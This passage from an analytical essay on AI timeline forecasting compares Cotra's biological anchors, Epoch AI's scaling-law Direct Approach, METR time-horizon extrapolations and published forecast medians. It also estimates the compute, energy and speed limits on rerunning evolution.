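Davidson's model still starts from a compute requirement, which he estimated using Cotra's method, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). His forecast therefore isn't independent evidence about the biological anchors. With the settings he chose, full automation arrived in 2040, while Astral Codex Ten gives his median as 2043. GATE, a later Epoch AI model that also includes automated research, gives 2034 with its median settings.

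### Estimating the requirement from scaling laws

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu published in 2023, uses scaling laws instead of biology. These laws describe how a model's prediction error varies with its size and training data. If nobody can tell a model's scientific papers from those of human scientists, the model can presumably do the intellectual work of writing them. The compute needed to reach that point is an upper limit on what the work requires, because a system could be just as useful without imitating people so closely.

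A scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022 shows how the calculation works:

error = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 comes from the unpredictability of the text, so no model can remove it. The other two terms measure how far the model falls short of perfect imitation. For DeepMind's Chinchilla, which took about 6e23 FLOP to train, they add up to 0.25 per token.

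That shortfall is also the average evidence a perfect judge gets from each token. Odds of ten to one require total evidence of ln 10, or about 2.3, so the judge needs about nine tokens to recognize Chinchilla at those odds. When compute is divided optimally between parameters and training text, the shortfall is roughly proportional to compute to the power −0.15. A model therefore needs about three million times as much compute to write ten times as much text before the judge recognizes it.

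For a paper of 10,000 tokens, the Direct Approach gives a requirement of roughly 1e43 FLOP if the judge is perfect. Human judges are less perceptive, and if they needed 100 times as many tokens to spot an imitation (an invented figure), the requirement would fall to about 1e30 FLOP. These results differ by 13 orders of magnitude, as do Cotra's lifetime and evolution medians. The Direct Approach does not require estimating the number of worms, but it depends heavily on how well people spot imitations. It also extends the scaling law far beyond the data behind it.

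### Extrapolating the length of tasks

METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete half of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. Most of the tasks involve software. In May 2026, METR estimated this time horizon at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

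The simplest forecast extends the trend in METR's time horizon. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, in an April 2026 update for the forecasting group AI Futures, used a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months. At four months per doubling, going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes seven doublings, or a little over two years. A forecaster still has to decide what task length corresponds to general intelligence. METR's horizon describes what a system can do after training, while Cotra's describes how long it takes a system to get feedback during training.

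The AI Futures model starts from METR's trend and forecasts an Automated Coder, a system that could replace all the programmers at an AI company. It uses the trend to estimate how much effective compute that milestone needs, then makes three adjustments:

- Growth in compute and research staff may slow, which would delay the date.
- AI may speed up AI research, which would bring it forward.
- Each doubling may be easier than the last, since a system that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an unlimited horizon.

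The last adjustment can greatly change the forecast. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the doubling times add up to 4 / 0.1 = 40 months. The horizon would become infinite at that point, whereas with constant doubling times it never would.

In December 2025, the model's median arrival date for the Automated Coder was late 2030 under Eli Lifland's settings. He set his own median at mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data, and gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after 2085. An earlier version had given 2027 to 2028. The developers attribute most of the change to better modeling of automated research rather than to new evidence.

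### How the forecasts have held up

Nobody can score these models on their main prediction yet. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field lacks resolved forecasts to check its methods against. For now, researchers can only compare the models' inputs with what has happened since.

In 2025, John Crox compared Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts with Epoch AI's data. According to Astral Codex Ten, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, but the data showed 10.7x. Their assumptions about spending and prices were fairly close, but they left out the lengthening of training runs and expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, whereas the figure in Crox's comparison was 200%. Cotra's inputs for the years after 2025 multiply out to only about 2.4x a year, so the 3.6x may include the rapid growth she expected before then. Effective compute would take 26 years to grow by ten orders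 of magnitude at 2.4x a year, 18 years at 3.6x and just under ten at 10.7x.

According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. Faster growth alone moved Crox's forecast from 2040 to late 2034. He also lowered the requirement for full automation from 1e36 to 2e32 effective FLOP, because he estimated that AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, a percentage he admits is hard to establish from data. The measured trends therefore support a date in the mid-2030s, and the last few years of the shift to 2030 depend on a guess about automation.

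Training runs have also passed the raw lifetime figure of 1e24 FLOP. Google's PaLM used 2.5e24 in 2022, and Grok 4 used about 5e26, the same amount as 500 human brains use from birth to age 32. None of these systems has had the impact of the Industrial Revolution. This rules out the simplest form of the lifetime anchor, in which AI learns as efficiently as a child. The estimate of the brain's computation could still be right, because a child's brain benefits from a design that evolved over a very long time.

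Cotra's adjusted median of 1e28 FLOP assumes 2020 methods, so a comparison with Grok 4 has to account for better algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, five years of progress make Grok 4's compute equivalent to about 240 times as much under 2020 methods, or 1.2e29 FLOP. If one repeats Cotra's update and excludes all requirements below that level, the lifetime anchor loses somewhat more than half of its probability, and its weight falls from 5% to about 2%. The remaining probability lies in a long tail of higher requirements.

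At Ho's rate of 10x a year, the same run would be equivalent to 5e31 FLOP with 2020 methods. That would exceed the short-horizon median of 1e31, so most of the probability on that hypothesis would have to be removed too. Fast algorithmic progress means that the compute requirements of the remaining hypotheses would be met sooner, but also that researchers have already tried more of the possibilities that require less compute, without success. A revised forecast should include both effects.

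Astral Codex Ten rejects the short-horizon hypothesis for another reason. It argues that AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds, but this confuses the two meanings of "horizon". Systems that learned mainly by predicting the next token now complete tasks lasting hours, which suggests that skills learned with quick feedback can transfer to longer work. Cotra had listed such transfer as a reason to expect a lower requirement. In 2020 she also described coding models that would improve by practicing on programs and checking whether the programs ran and passed their tests. Developers have since used this method widely.

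The superforecasters did worse on one input that has already been tested, the cost of the most expensive training run. Two years after Cotra's report, they predicted that this would reach $35 million by the end of 2024, but Hadshar found that a run had passed that figure by 2023. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was much higher than the estimates at that time, and she had become less confident of it in 2022.

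Hobbhahn pointed out that Cotra's curves show wide uncertainty about the compute requirement but assume single values for the speed of algorithmic progress and the fall in compute prices, which weakens all of her results. Since the speed of algorithmic progress turned out to be her largest error, the 8% chance she gave to transformative AI by 2030 was probably too low, even given what people knew then.

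### Do biological quantities matter at all?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that we can infer little about how much one needs from how much the other needs. Alexander illustrates the objection with a Victorian scientist who sees that the moon travels through space and predicts that people will travel through space once they can build ships as large as the moon.

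Yudkowsky also expected a new method to make Cotra's calculation obsolete. He reasoned that if existing methods would only succeed in the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better before then. This led him to an earlier date than Cotra's, though he did not estimate the compute required.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky answers that most of this criticism is aimed at assumptions about how people will develop transformative AI that the report does not make. He treats the estimates as bounds on the date rather than a description of the likely route. This defends the evolution anchor well, because that anchor only has to exceed the compute that some workable method requires. It is less convincing for the medium-horizon hypothesis, which has the most weight and largely determines the median. That hypothesis assumes the size of the brain indicates roughly how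 large the AI must be, so Yudkowsky's objection applies to it in full.

Alexander argues in his later review that events have mostly favored Cotra's method. No new approach has replaced deep learning, and performance has continued to improve fairly predictably with effective compute. He counts the reasoning models of 2024 as a change in the rate of progress, too small to be the kind of breakthrough Yudkowsky had in mind. However, he grants that Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date than Cotra did. Smooth progress with more compute is evidence for the supply side of her model, but it doesn't establish whether her estimates of the compute required are right.

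The record of brain-based forecasts is too mixed to settle the dispute. The AI Futures developers note that Moravec predicted in 1988 that general AI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg both predicted in about 2000 that it would arrive in the late 2020s. The developers still think all three men's forecasts did well compared with those of their contemporaries.

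### How much depends on Moore's law

The blogger nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's conclusion mostly restates an assumption that Moore's law will continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper, any requirement eventually becomes affordable, even a simulation of animal evolution. Alexander replied that the continuation of Moore's law is one of several background conditions, and that the model is still useful because it calculates when the requirement becomes affordable. But he thinks nostalgebraist was right on the deeper point that a complicated model can depend on one or two rough guesses. Nostalgebraist mentioned in passing that algorithmic progress was one of them.

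In the reconstruction of Cotra's supply curve, the objection has most force after the early 2040s, when spending approaches its cap. Between 2020 and 2050, spending adds more than five orders of magnitude to effective compute, starting from the roughly $1 million that AlphaStar cost, while cheaper computation adds 3.6 and better algorithms add about three. Once spending nears the cap, falling prices provide about half of the growth. If prices stopped falling in 2040, the effective compute affordable in 2050 would be 16 times lower, which would delay the medium-horizon date by a few years. The evolution anchor needs decades of further growth after the cap, so without Moore's law it might never become affordable.

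### Current forecasts

Published medians differ by decades, partly because they refer to different events. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. Their median for the full automation of labor was 2116. Full automation also requires companies to adopt the machines, but that can hardly account for the 69-year difference. The wording of the question can shift answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

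The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, published newer results in June 2026. Its experts gave a median date of 2050, and its superforecasters 2047, for AI that outperforms nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. These dates assume that such AI arrives before 2100, which the experts gave an 80% chance. Their forecasts therefore imply only about a 40% chance (half of 80%) that it arrives by 2050, so their overall median is later than 2050.

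Users of the forecasting site Metaculus expect it sooner. In July 2026 their median was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system.

| Forecast | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system, by the site's own criteria | October 2032 |
| Lifland, December 2025 | AI replaces all programmers at an AI company | mid-2032 |
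| GATE, default settings | General AI, in a model with automated research | 2034 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | AI outperforms nearly all professionals, if it does so before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | The same | 2050 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labor | 2116 |

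Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts from prediction markets and compute-based models now center on the 2030s, while some leaders of AI companies expect general AI within one to four years. They also find that people with similar training who use the same definition and data still reach very different conclusions.

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave conflicting answers. They put the chance of general AI by 2070 at 13%. When Hadshar's survey defined transformative AI as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%, they gave it a 3.75% chance by 2070 but only 3% by 2100. Cotra's model gives transformative AI about a 35% chance by 2070 when it uses the superforecasters' own predictions about prices, spending and algorithms. Most of the difference between that and their direct forecast must come from things her model leaves out, or from their disagreement with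 her compute requirements.

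## The two kinds of timeline compared

Forecasts use the same formula whether they estimate the compute requirement from evolution, brains or scaling laws. The largest known training run, Grok 4's, used about 5e26 FLOP in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Cotra's estimate of 1e41 FLOP for evolution is 14.3 orders of magnitude higher. Closing that gap would take 96 years at one order of magnitude every 6.7 years, the rate Shulman and Bostrom used in 2012. It would take 20 years at 5x a year, the growth rate of training compute since 2020, and 14 years at 10.7x a year, the growth rate of effective compute that Astral Codex Ten reports.

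The table applies these rates to four estimates: Cotra's 1e41, Erdil's energy-based 1e45, Mahoney's 1e50 for the operations inside cells, and 1e60 from counting atoms. The savings are two of those Shulman and Bostrom thought better search might achieve.

| Estimate (FLOP) | Saving (orders of magnitude) | 10x every 6.7 years | 5x a year | 10.7x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e41 | 0 | 2121 | 2045 | 2039 |
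| 1e41 | 5 | 2087 | 2038 | 2034 |
| 1e41 | 10 | 2054 | 2031 | 2029 |
| 1e45 | 0 | 2148 | 2051 | 2043 |
| 1e45 | 5 | 2114 | 2044 | 2038 |
| 1e45 | 10 | 2081 | 2037 | 2033 |
| 1e50 | 0 | 2181 | 2058 | 2048 |
| 1e50 | 5 | 2148 | 2051 | 2043 |
| 1e50 | 10 | 2114 | 2044 | 2038 |
| 1e60 | 0 | 2248 | 2073 | 2057 |
| 1e60 | 5 | 2215 | 2065 | 2052 |
| 1e60 | 10 | 2181 | 2058 | 2048 |

Raising the compute requirement from 1e41 to 1e60 FLOP delays the forecast date by 127 years at the slowest rate, but by only 18 at the fastest. Astral Codex Ten's review mistakenly gives Cotra's evolution anchor as 1e45 FLOP, which is off by a factor of 10,000. That error would move the date by 27 years at Shulman and Bostrom's rate and by less than six at 5x a year.

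None of these dates includes a correction for luck, and some in the last column include algorithmic gains twice. The savings come from better algorithms, but the 10.7x rate already includes a threefold yearly gain from them. For 1e41 FLOP with a saving of five orders of magnitude, the 2034 date includes another 4.3 orders of algorithmic gains.

### Why the short dates are not forecasts

The dates in the last two columns assume that growth measured over a few years will continue for decades. If growth were 2.5x a year, the rate Epoch AI gives for the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, 1e41 FLOP would be 36 years away instead of 20.

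If 5x annual growth lasts until 2030 and spending then stays flat, the only further gains would come from chips delivering 1.5x more computation per dollar each year. The largest run would reach about 1.6e30 FLOP in 2030, but would not reach the 1e41 FLOP of an evolution-scale run until around 2092. The slowdown would delay the evolution-scale run by nearly half a century. It would hardly affect the shortest trend-based forecasts, because a system that needed 1e30 FLOP would still arrive by 2030.

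Cotra's own model gave a similar date because she also limited how long growth could last. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* reports that, on the evolution anchor alone, her probability of transformative AI doesn't reach 50% until around 2090 and then stays almost flat. By then only GDP growth is still increasing the compute available, because algorithmic progress has also reached her limit for this anchor, a 100,000-fold gain. A rough reconstruction shows how much her date depends on that gain. If 1% of US GDP is about $2 trillion in 2090 and a dollar buys 1e23 FLOP, a project can afford 2e35 FLOP. The algorithmic gain raises this to the equivalent of 2e40 FLOP, within a factor of five of the anchor's median.

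Algorithmic gains matter even more for the 2039 date, since they would have to supply about 6.6 of the 14.3 orders of magnitude. But researchers measured those gains on networks trained by gradient descent, and a change such as the switch to Transformers does not reduce the computation needed to simulate a nematode or to find out whether it survives. If none of the gains carried over, physical computation growing 3.6x a year would reach 1e41 FLOP in about 2051.

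Evolutionary search will improve too, as Sarkar and colleagues' hundredfold speed-up shows. But nobody has measured whether such gains come at a steady yearly rate, or whether they apply to a search that also has to find the network's design.

### How much energy the run would take

Nvidia's H100 performs about 1e15 16-bit FLOP per second at 700 watts, or 1.4e12 FLOP per joule. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) lists Meta's MTIA as the most efficient AI chip as of October 2024, at up to 2.1e12 FLOP per joule. These are peak figures for the chips alone, so a working data center performs fewer operations per joule. At the H100's peak efficiency, 1e41 FLOP would take 7e28 joules.

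*Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (Argus Media, 2026), citing the think tank Ember, reports that the world used 31,779 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, or 1.1e20 joules. At that rate, the world would take about 600 million years to use as much electricity as the run would need, which is roughly as long as animals have existed. Nature could do so much computation on little power because it spread the work over that whole period.

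More efficient chips would help, but only up to a limit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated that limit for CMOS, the technology in nearly all of today's processors. They added the energy needed to switch transistors to the energy needed to charge the wires between them:

energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Q is the energy per switch and N is the number of switches per operation. Each switch charges at least one wire of length L, with capacitance C per unit length, at voltage V. For 4-bit arithmetic, the simplest they considered, they allowed 30 to 3,000 switches per operation, at 3e-20 to 1e-18 joules each. In the middle of these ranges, the transistors use about 5e-17 joules per operation and the wires use about four times as much.

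Ho and colleagues drew values at random from all the ranges and got a typical limit of 4.7e15 FLOP per joule for 4-bit numbers. Multiplying 16-bit numbers takes about 16 times as much energy, because the circuit grows with the square of the number of bits. The 16-bit limit is therefore 2.9e14 FLOP per joule, 207 times the H100's efficiency. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way. If efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, chips will reach the 16-bit limit about 16 years after the H100, around 2039.

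Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) is less optimistic, estimating that conventional chips can become only about ten times more efficient. The presentation also describes adiabatic switching, which gets past this limit by recovering most of the energy stored in a circuit instead of losing it as heat. This could improve efficiency more than a hundredfold, but Ho and colleagues left it out because chips would have to be substantially redesigned.

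The last column of the next table shows by how many orders of magnitude a better search method would have to reduce Cotra's 1e41 FLOP for a project to finish in one year using all of the world's 2025 electricity. The bottom row uses a figure for chips that erase about ten bits per operation at Landauer's minimum energy. The figure comes from Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note.

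| Chips | FLOP per joule | Joules for 1e41 FLOP | Years of world electricity | Orders left for better search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.4e12 | 7e28 | 600 million | 8.8 |
| Ten times the H100, the stricter limit | 1.4e13 | 7e27 | 60 million | 7.8 |
| CMOS limit, 16-bit | 2.9e14 | 3e26 | 3 million | 6.5 |
| CMOS limit, 4-bit | 4.7e15 | 2e25 | 190,000 | 5.3 |
| Landauer limit, 8-bit | 3e19 | 3e21 | 29 | 1.5 |

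The savings needed are four orders of magnitude larger for 1e45 FLOP, nine for 1e50 and nineteen for 1e60. A project that had a tenth of the world's electricity would need savings ten times larger, and one that ran for ten years would need savings ten times smaller. Ho and colleagues did a similar calculation with all the energy the world uses, not just electricity, and concluded that training runs beyond about 1e35 FLOP would probably require radical changes in hardware.

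For 1e41 FLOP, better search has to save five to nine orders of magnitude on conventional chips. Shulman and Bostrom's middle figure of ten orders would be enough, but their lowest figure of five would fall slightly short even on the most efficient conventional chips. For 1e50 FLOP, saving ten orders is not enough on any conventional chip.

Energy also limits how long the 5x trend can last. If the chips that trained Grok 4 were as efficient as H100s at peak, the run used about 0.1 terawatt-hours. If computation grows 5x a year and efficiency grows 1.4x, the energy used per run grows about 3.6x a year. By 2035, a single run would use as much electricity as the world did in 2025 and still fall more than seven orders of magnitude short of 1e41 FLOP.

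Cost is a tighter limit than supply. Ho and colleagues put the US industrial electricity price at about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, so a dollar buys 3.6e7 joules. At the 16-bit limit, that is enough for at most 1e22 FLOP, even if the chips are free. One percent of US GDP, about $330 billion, would buy at most 3e33 FLOP. Cotra's long-run price of 1e23 FLOP per dollar therefore requires lower-precision arithmetic, cheaper electricity or a different kind of chip.

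The world could also produce far more energy. Forethought estimates that solar power on Earth could raise the energy the economy captures about 3,000-fold, and that AI might use 10% to 30% of electricity. At 20%, AI would have about 7e22 joules a year. With that much energy, conventional 16-bit chips would take 5,000 years to perform 1e41 FLOP, while chips at the Landauer limit would take less than three weeks. Even with a billion times more energy, from capturing all of the Sun's output, Landauer-limited chips would need about 500 million years to perform 1e60 FLOP. Reversible computers could in principle do better. Without them or a better search method, no amount of economic growth in this solar system would make simulated evolution practical if the 1e60 estimate is right.

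### Speed

Even with unlimited electricity, a computer could not faithfully rerun evolution in one year. Cotra's count covers 1e16 seconds of evolution, so the computer would have to simulate each second of an animal's life in about 3 nanoseconds. An H100 running at 1.83 billion cycles per second completes fewer than six cycles in those 3 nanoseconds, and a signal moving at the speed of light travels less than a meter.

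Adding more computers does not solve this, because what a worm does now depends on what it did a moment ago. If the simulation updated each animal ten times per simulated second, which is slow for a nervous system, and each update took 100 clock cycles, the run would last more than 170 years.

An engineer could avoid this by replacing long histories with larger populations, or by testing animals for a few minutes instead of simulating their whole lives. But larger populations need more memory. A commenter on *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* points out that memory per dollar has grown only about 18% a year since 2010, while Cotra assumes computation per dollar will grow 32% a year. Shorter tests would reduce computation as well as time, but they might not select for abilities that help an animal only over months or years.

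### What the two approaches depend on

| | Simulated evolution | Forecasts from current trends |
|---|---|---|
| Main assumption | A rerun would probably succeed | Current methods will keep improving with effective compute |
| Estimated requirement | 1e40 to 1e60 FLOP | 1e27 to 1e41 effective FLOP in one Epoch AI estimate |
| Input that moves the date most | Long-run growth in computation | The compute requirement |
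| What could prove it wrong | Almost nothing before a run of comparable size | Growth rates each year, and forecast dates as they pass |

The trend-based range comes from Epoch AI's *2023 Impact Report*, which describes the method as speculative. The range is for AI that can do most economically useful tasks, and it counts algorithmic progress from 2024. Its top equals Cotra's evolution anchor, so a forecast based on modern AI does not necessarily rule out needing as much compute as evolution. If algorithms improved threefold in the following year, Grok 4 has already passed the bottom of the range.

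The assumed growth rate matters more to an evolutionary date than to a trend-based one because the gap between current and required compute is larger. For 1e41 FLOP, replacing 5x a year with Shulman and Bostrom's rate adds 75 years. That slower rate is still relevant because it is roughly what would remain if spending stopped growing. Going from the simplest neuron model to the most detailed adds only about 10 years at 5x a year. For a trend-based forecast, going from the bottom to the top of Epoch AI's range adds nearly 14 years at 10.7x a year. If the requirement were 1e34 FLOP, roughly the middle of that range, an error as large as Cotra's (expecting 3.6x growth instead of 10.7x) would move the date by only six years.

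The two approaches are not fully independent. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that all of Cotra's anchors depend on how much computation a brain performs, and that the published estimates Carlsmith collected range from 1e12 to 7e21 FLOP/s. If Carlsmith's central estimate is wrong, Cotra's evolution anchor and her forecasts for brain-sized networks are wrong in the same direction. Forecasts that extrapolate METR's time horizons avoid this problem because they don't use an estimate of the brain's computation.

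Both approaches also treat computation as the main variable and assume that people will have the software ready when the hardware arrives. In comments that Ahuja and Schmidt summarize, Carl Shulman and another commenter defend the assumption about software by arguing that researchers find the best algorithms for a given amount of computation fairly quickly. Jennifer Lin disagrees. She can imagine general intelligence requiring a more efficient approach than deep learning, with the necessary breakthroughs taking well over 30 years. If she is right, both approaches could give dates that are far too early.

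The two kinds of timeline differ most in how much they depend on current methods. If more effective compute stopped making systems more capable, trend-based forecasts would lose their main support. A rerun of evolution would still be possible in principle, because it does not depend on deep learning, but the energy it would need makes it a poor fallback unless search becomes much more efficient.

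Events can test trend-based forecasts, and have already contradicted some of Cotra's assumptions. But a forecaster can always respond to a missed date by raising the estimate of how much compute is needed, and Epoch AI's range is easily wide enough to allow this.

The evolutionary figure is much harder to test. Its upper limit of 1e41 FLOP would still hold if general intelligence arrived after 1e30 FLOP, or if it had not arrived after 1e35. Only a run on the scale of evolution itself could refute the limit directly, and nobody can afford one. Smaller experiments, such as evolving a nematode's behavior, can test only parts of the estimate.

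Ahuja and Schmidt find such large figures hard to take seriously because so much AI progress has required so little computation. At Cotra's rate of 1e25 FLOP/s, training Grok 4 took as much computation as 50 seconds of evolution. This comparison undermines the large figures less than it seems to, because Grok 4 learned from text by people whose brains had already evolved. It is strong evidence that engineers with access to human knowledge can build capable systems with far less computation than evolution used, but not that evolution could have been equally quick.

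### When evolution sets an upper limit

Evolution's own computation, E, is a sound upper limit if the expected cost of a rerun, (s × E + V) / p, does not exceed it. With s as the fraction left after savings, V as the cost of the environment and p as the chance of success, the condition is

s + V/E ≤ p

If p is 0.9 and the environment adds little, a saving of about 10% is enough. If p is one in a thousand, the saving on the search has to exceed a factor of 1,000, and the environment has to take less than a thousandth of E.

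The condition is slightly different if the luck came from hard steps and an engineer can run one long simulation instead of many separate ones. With Erdil's figure for the number of planets, six equally hard steps require a saving of 3.3 orders of magnitude. Three steps require 6.7, so five would be too few but ten would be enough.

If V were as large as E, as Cotra's comparison with video games might suggest, the condition could never hold. But an engineer who tests fewer animals would also need fewer or smaller environments. If V shrinks with the search and always equals s × E, the condition becomes 2s ≤ p, which is much easier to meet.

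It also matters whether s is below one. Ahuja and Schmidt say the upper limit depends on the assumption that human-designed architectures and search methods are at least as efficient as natural selection. Lin's review gives a reason to doubt this. Brains have complicated feedback connections, and their structure changes during life, whereas the networks of 2020 had simpler designs that people fixed before training. Evolution searched a space of designs that contained the human brain. An engineer who searches a different space might find a solution sooner, or might never find one because that space contains none. Lin suggests estimating how large a space must be to include the brains evolution produced, and then how much computation searching it would take, but she gives no figure.

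Finally, even if evolution's true total is an upper limit, 1e41 may not be, because neurons may need far more computation than Cotra assumed. A higher estimate of E would be a safer limit, but it would also be further beyond what any project could run.

If the condition fails, evolution's success cannot establish an upper limit on the computation needed for general intelligence, though another method may still need much less than evolution used. Even a valid limit does not set a latest date unless somebody can carry out that much computation. Doing so with conventional 16-bit chips and a year of the world's electricity would require s to be below about 3e-7, a far stricter condition than the upper limit itself requires if success is likely.
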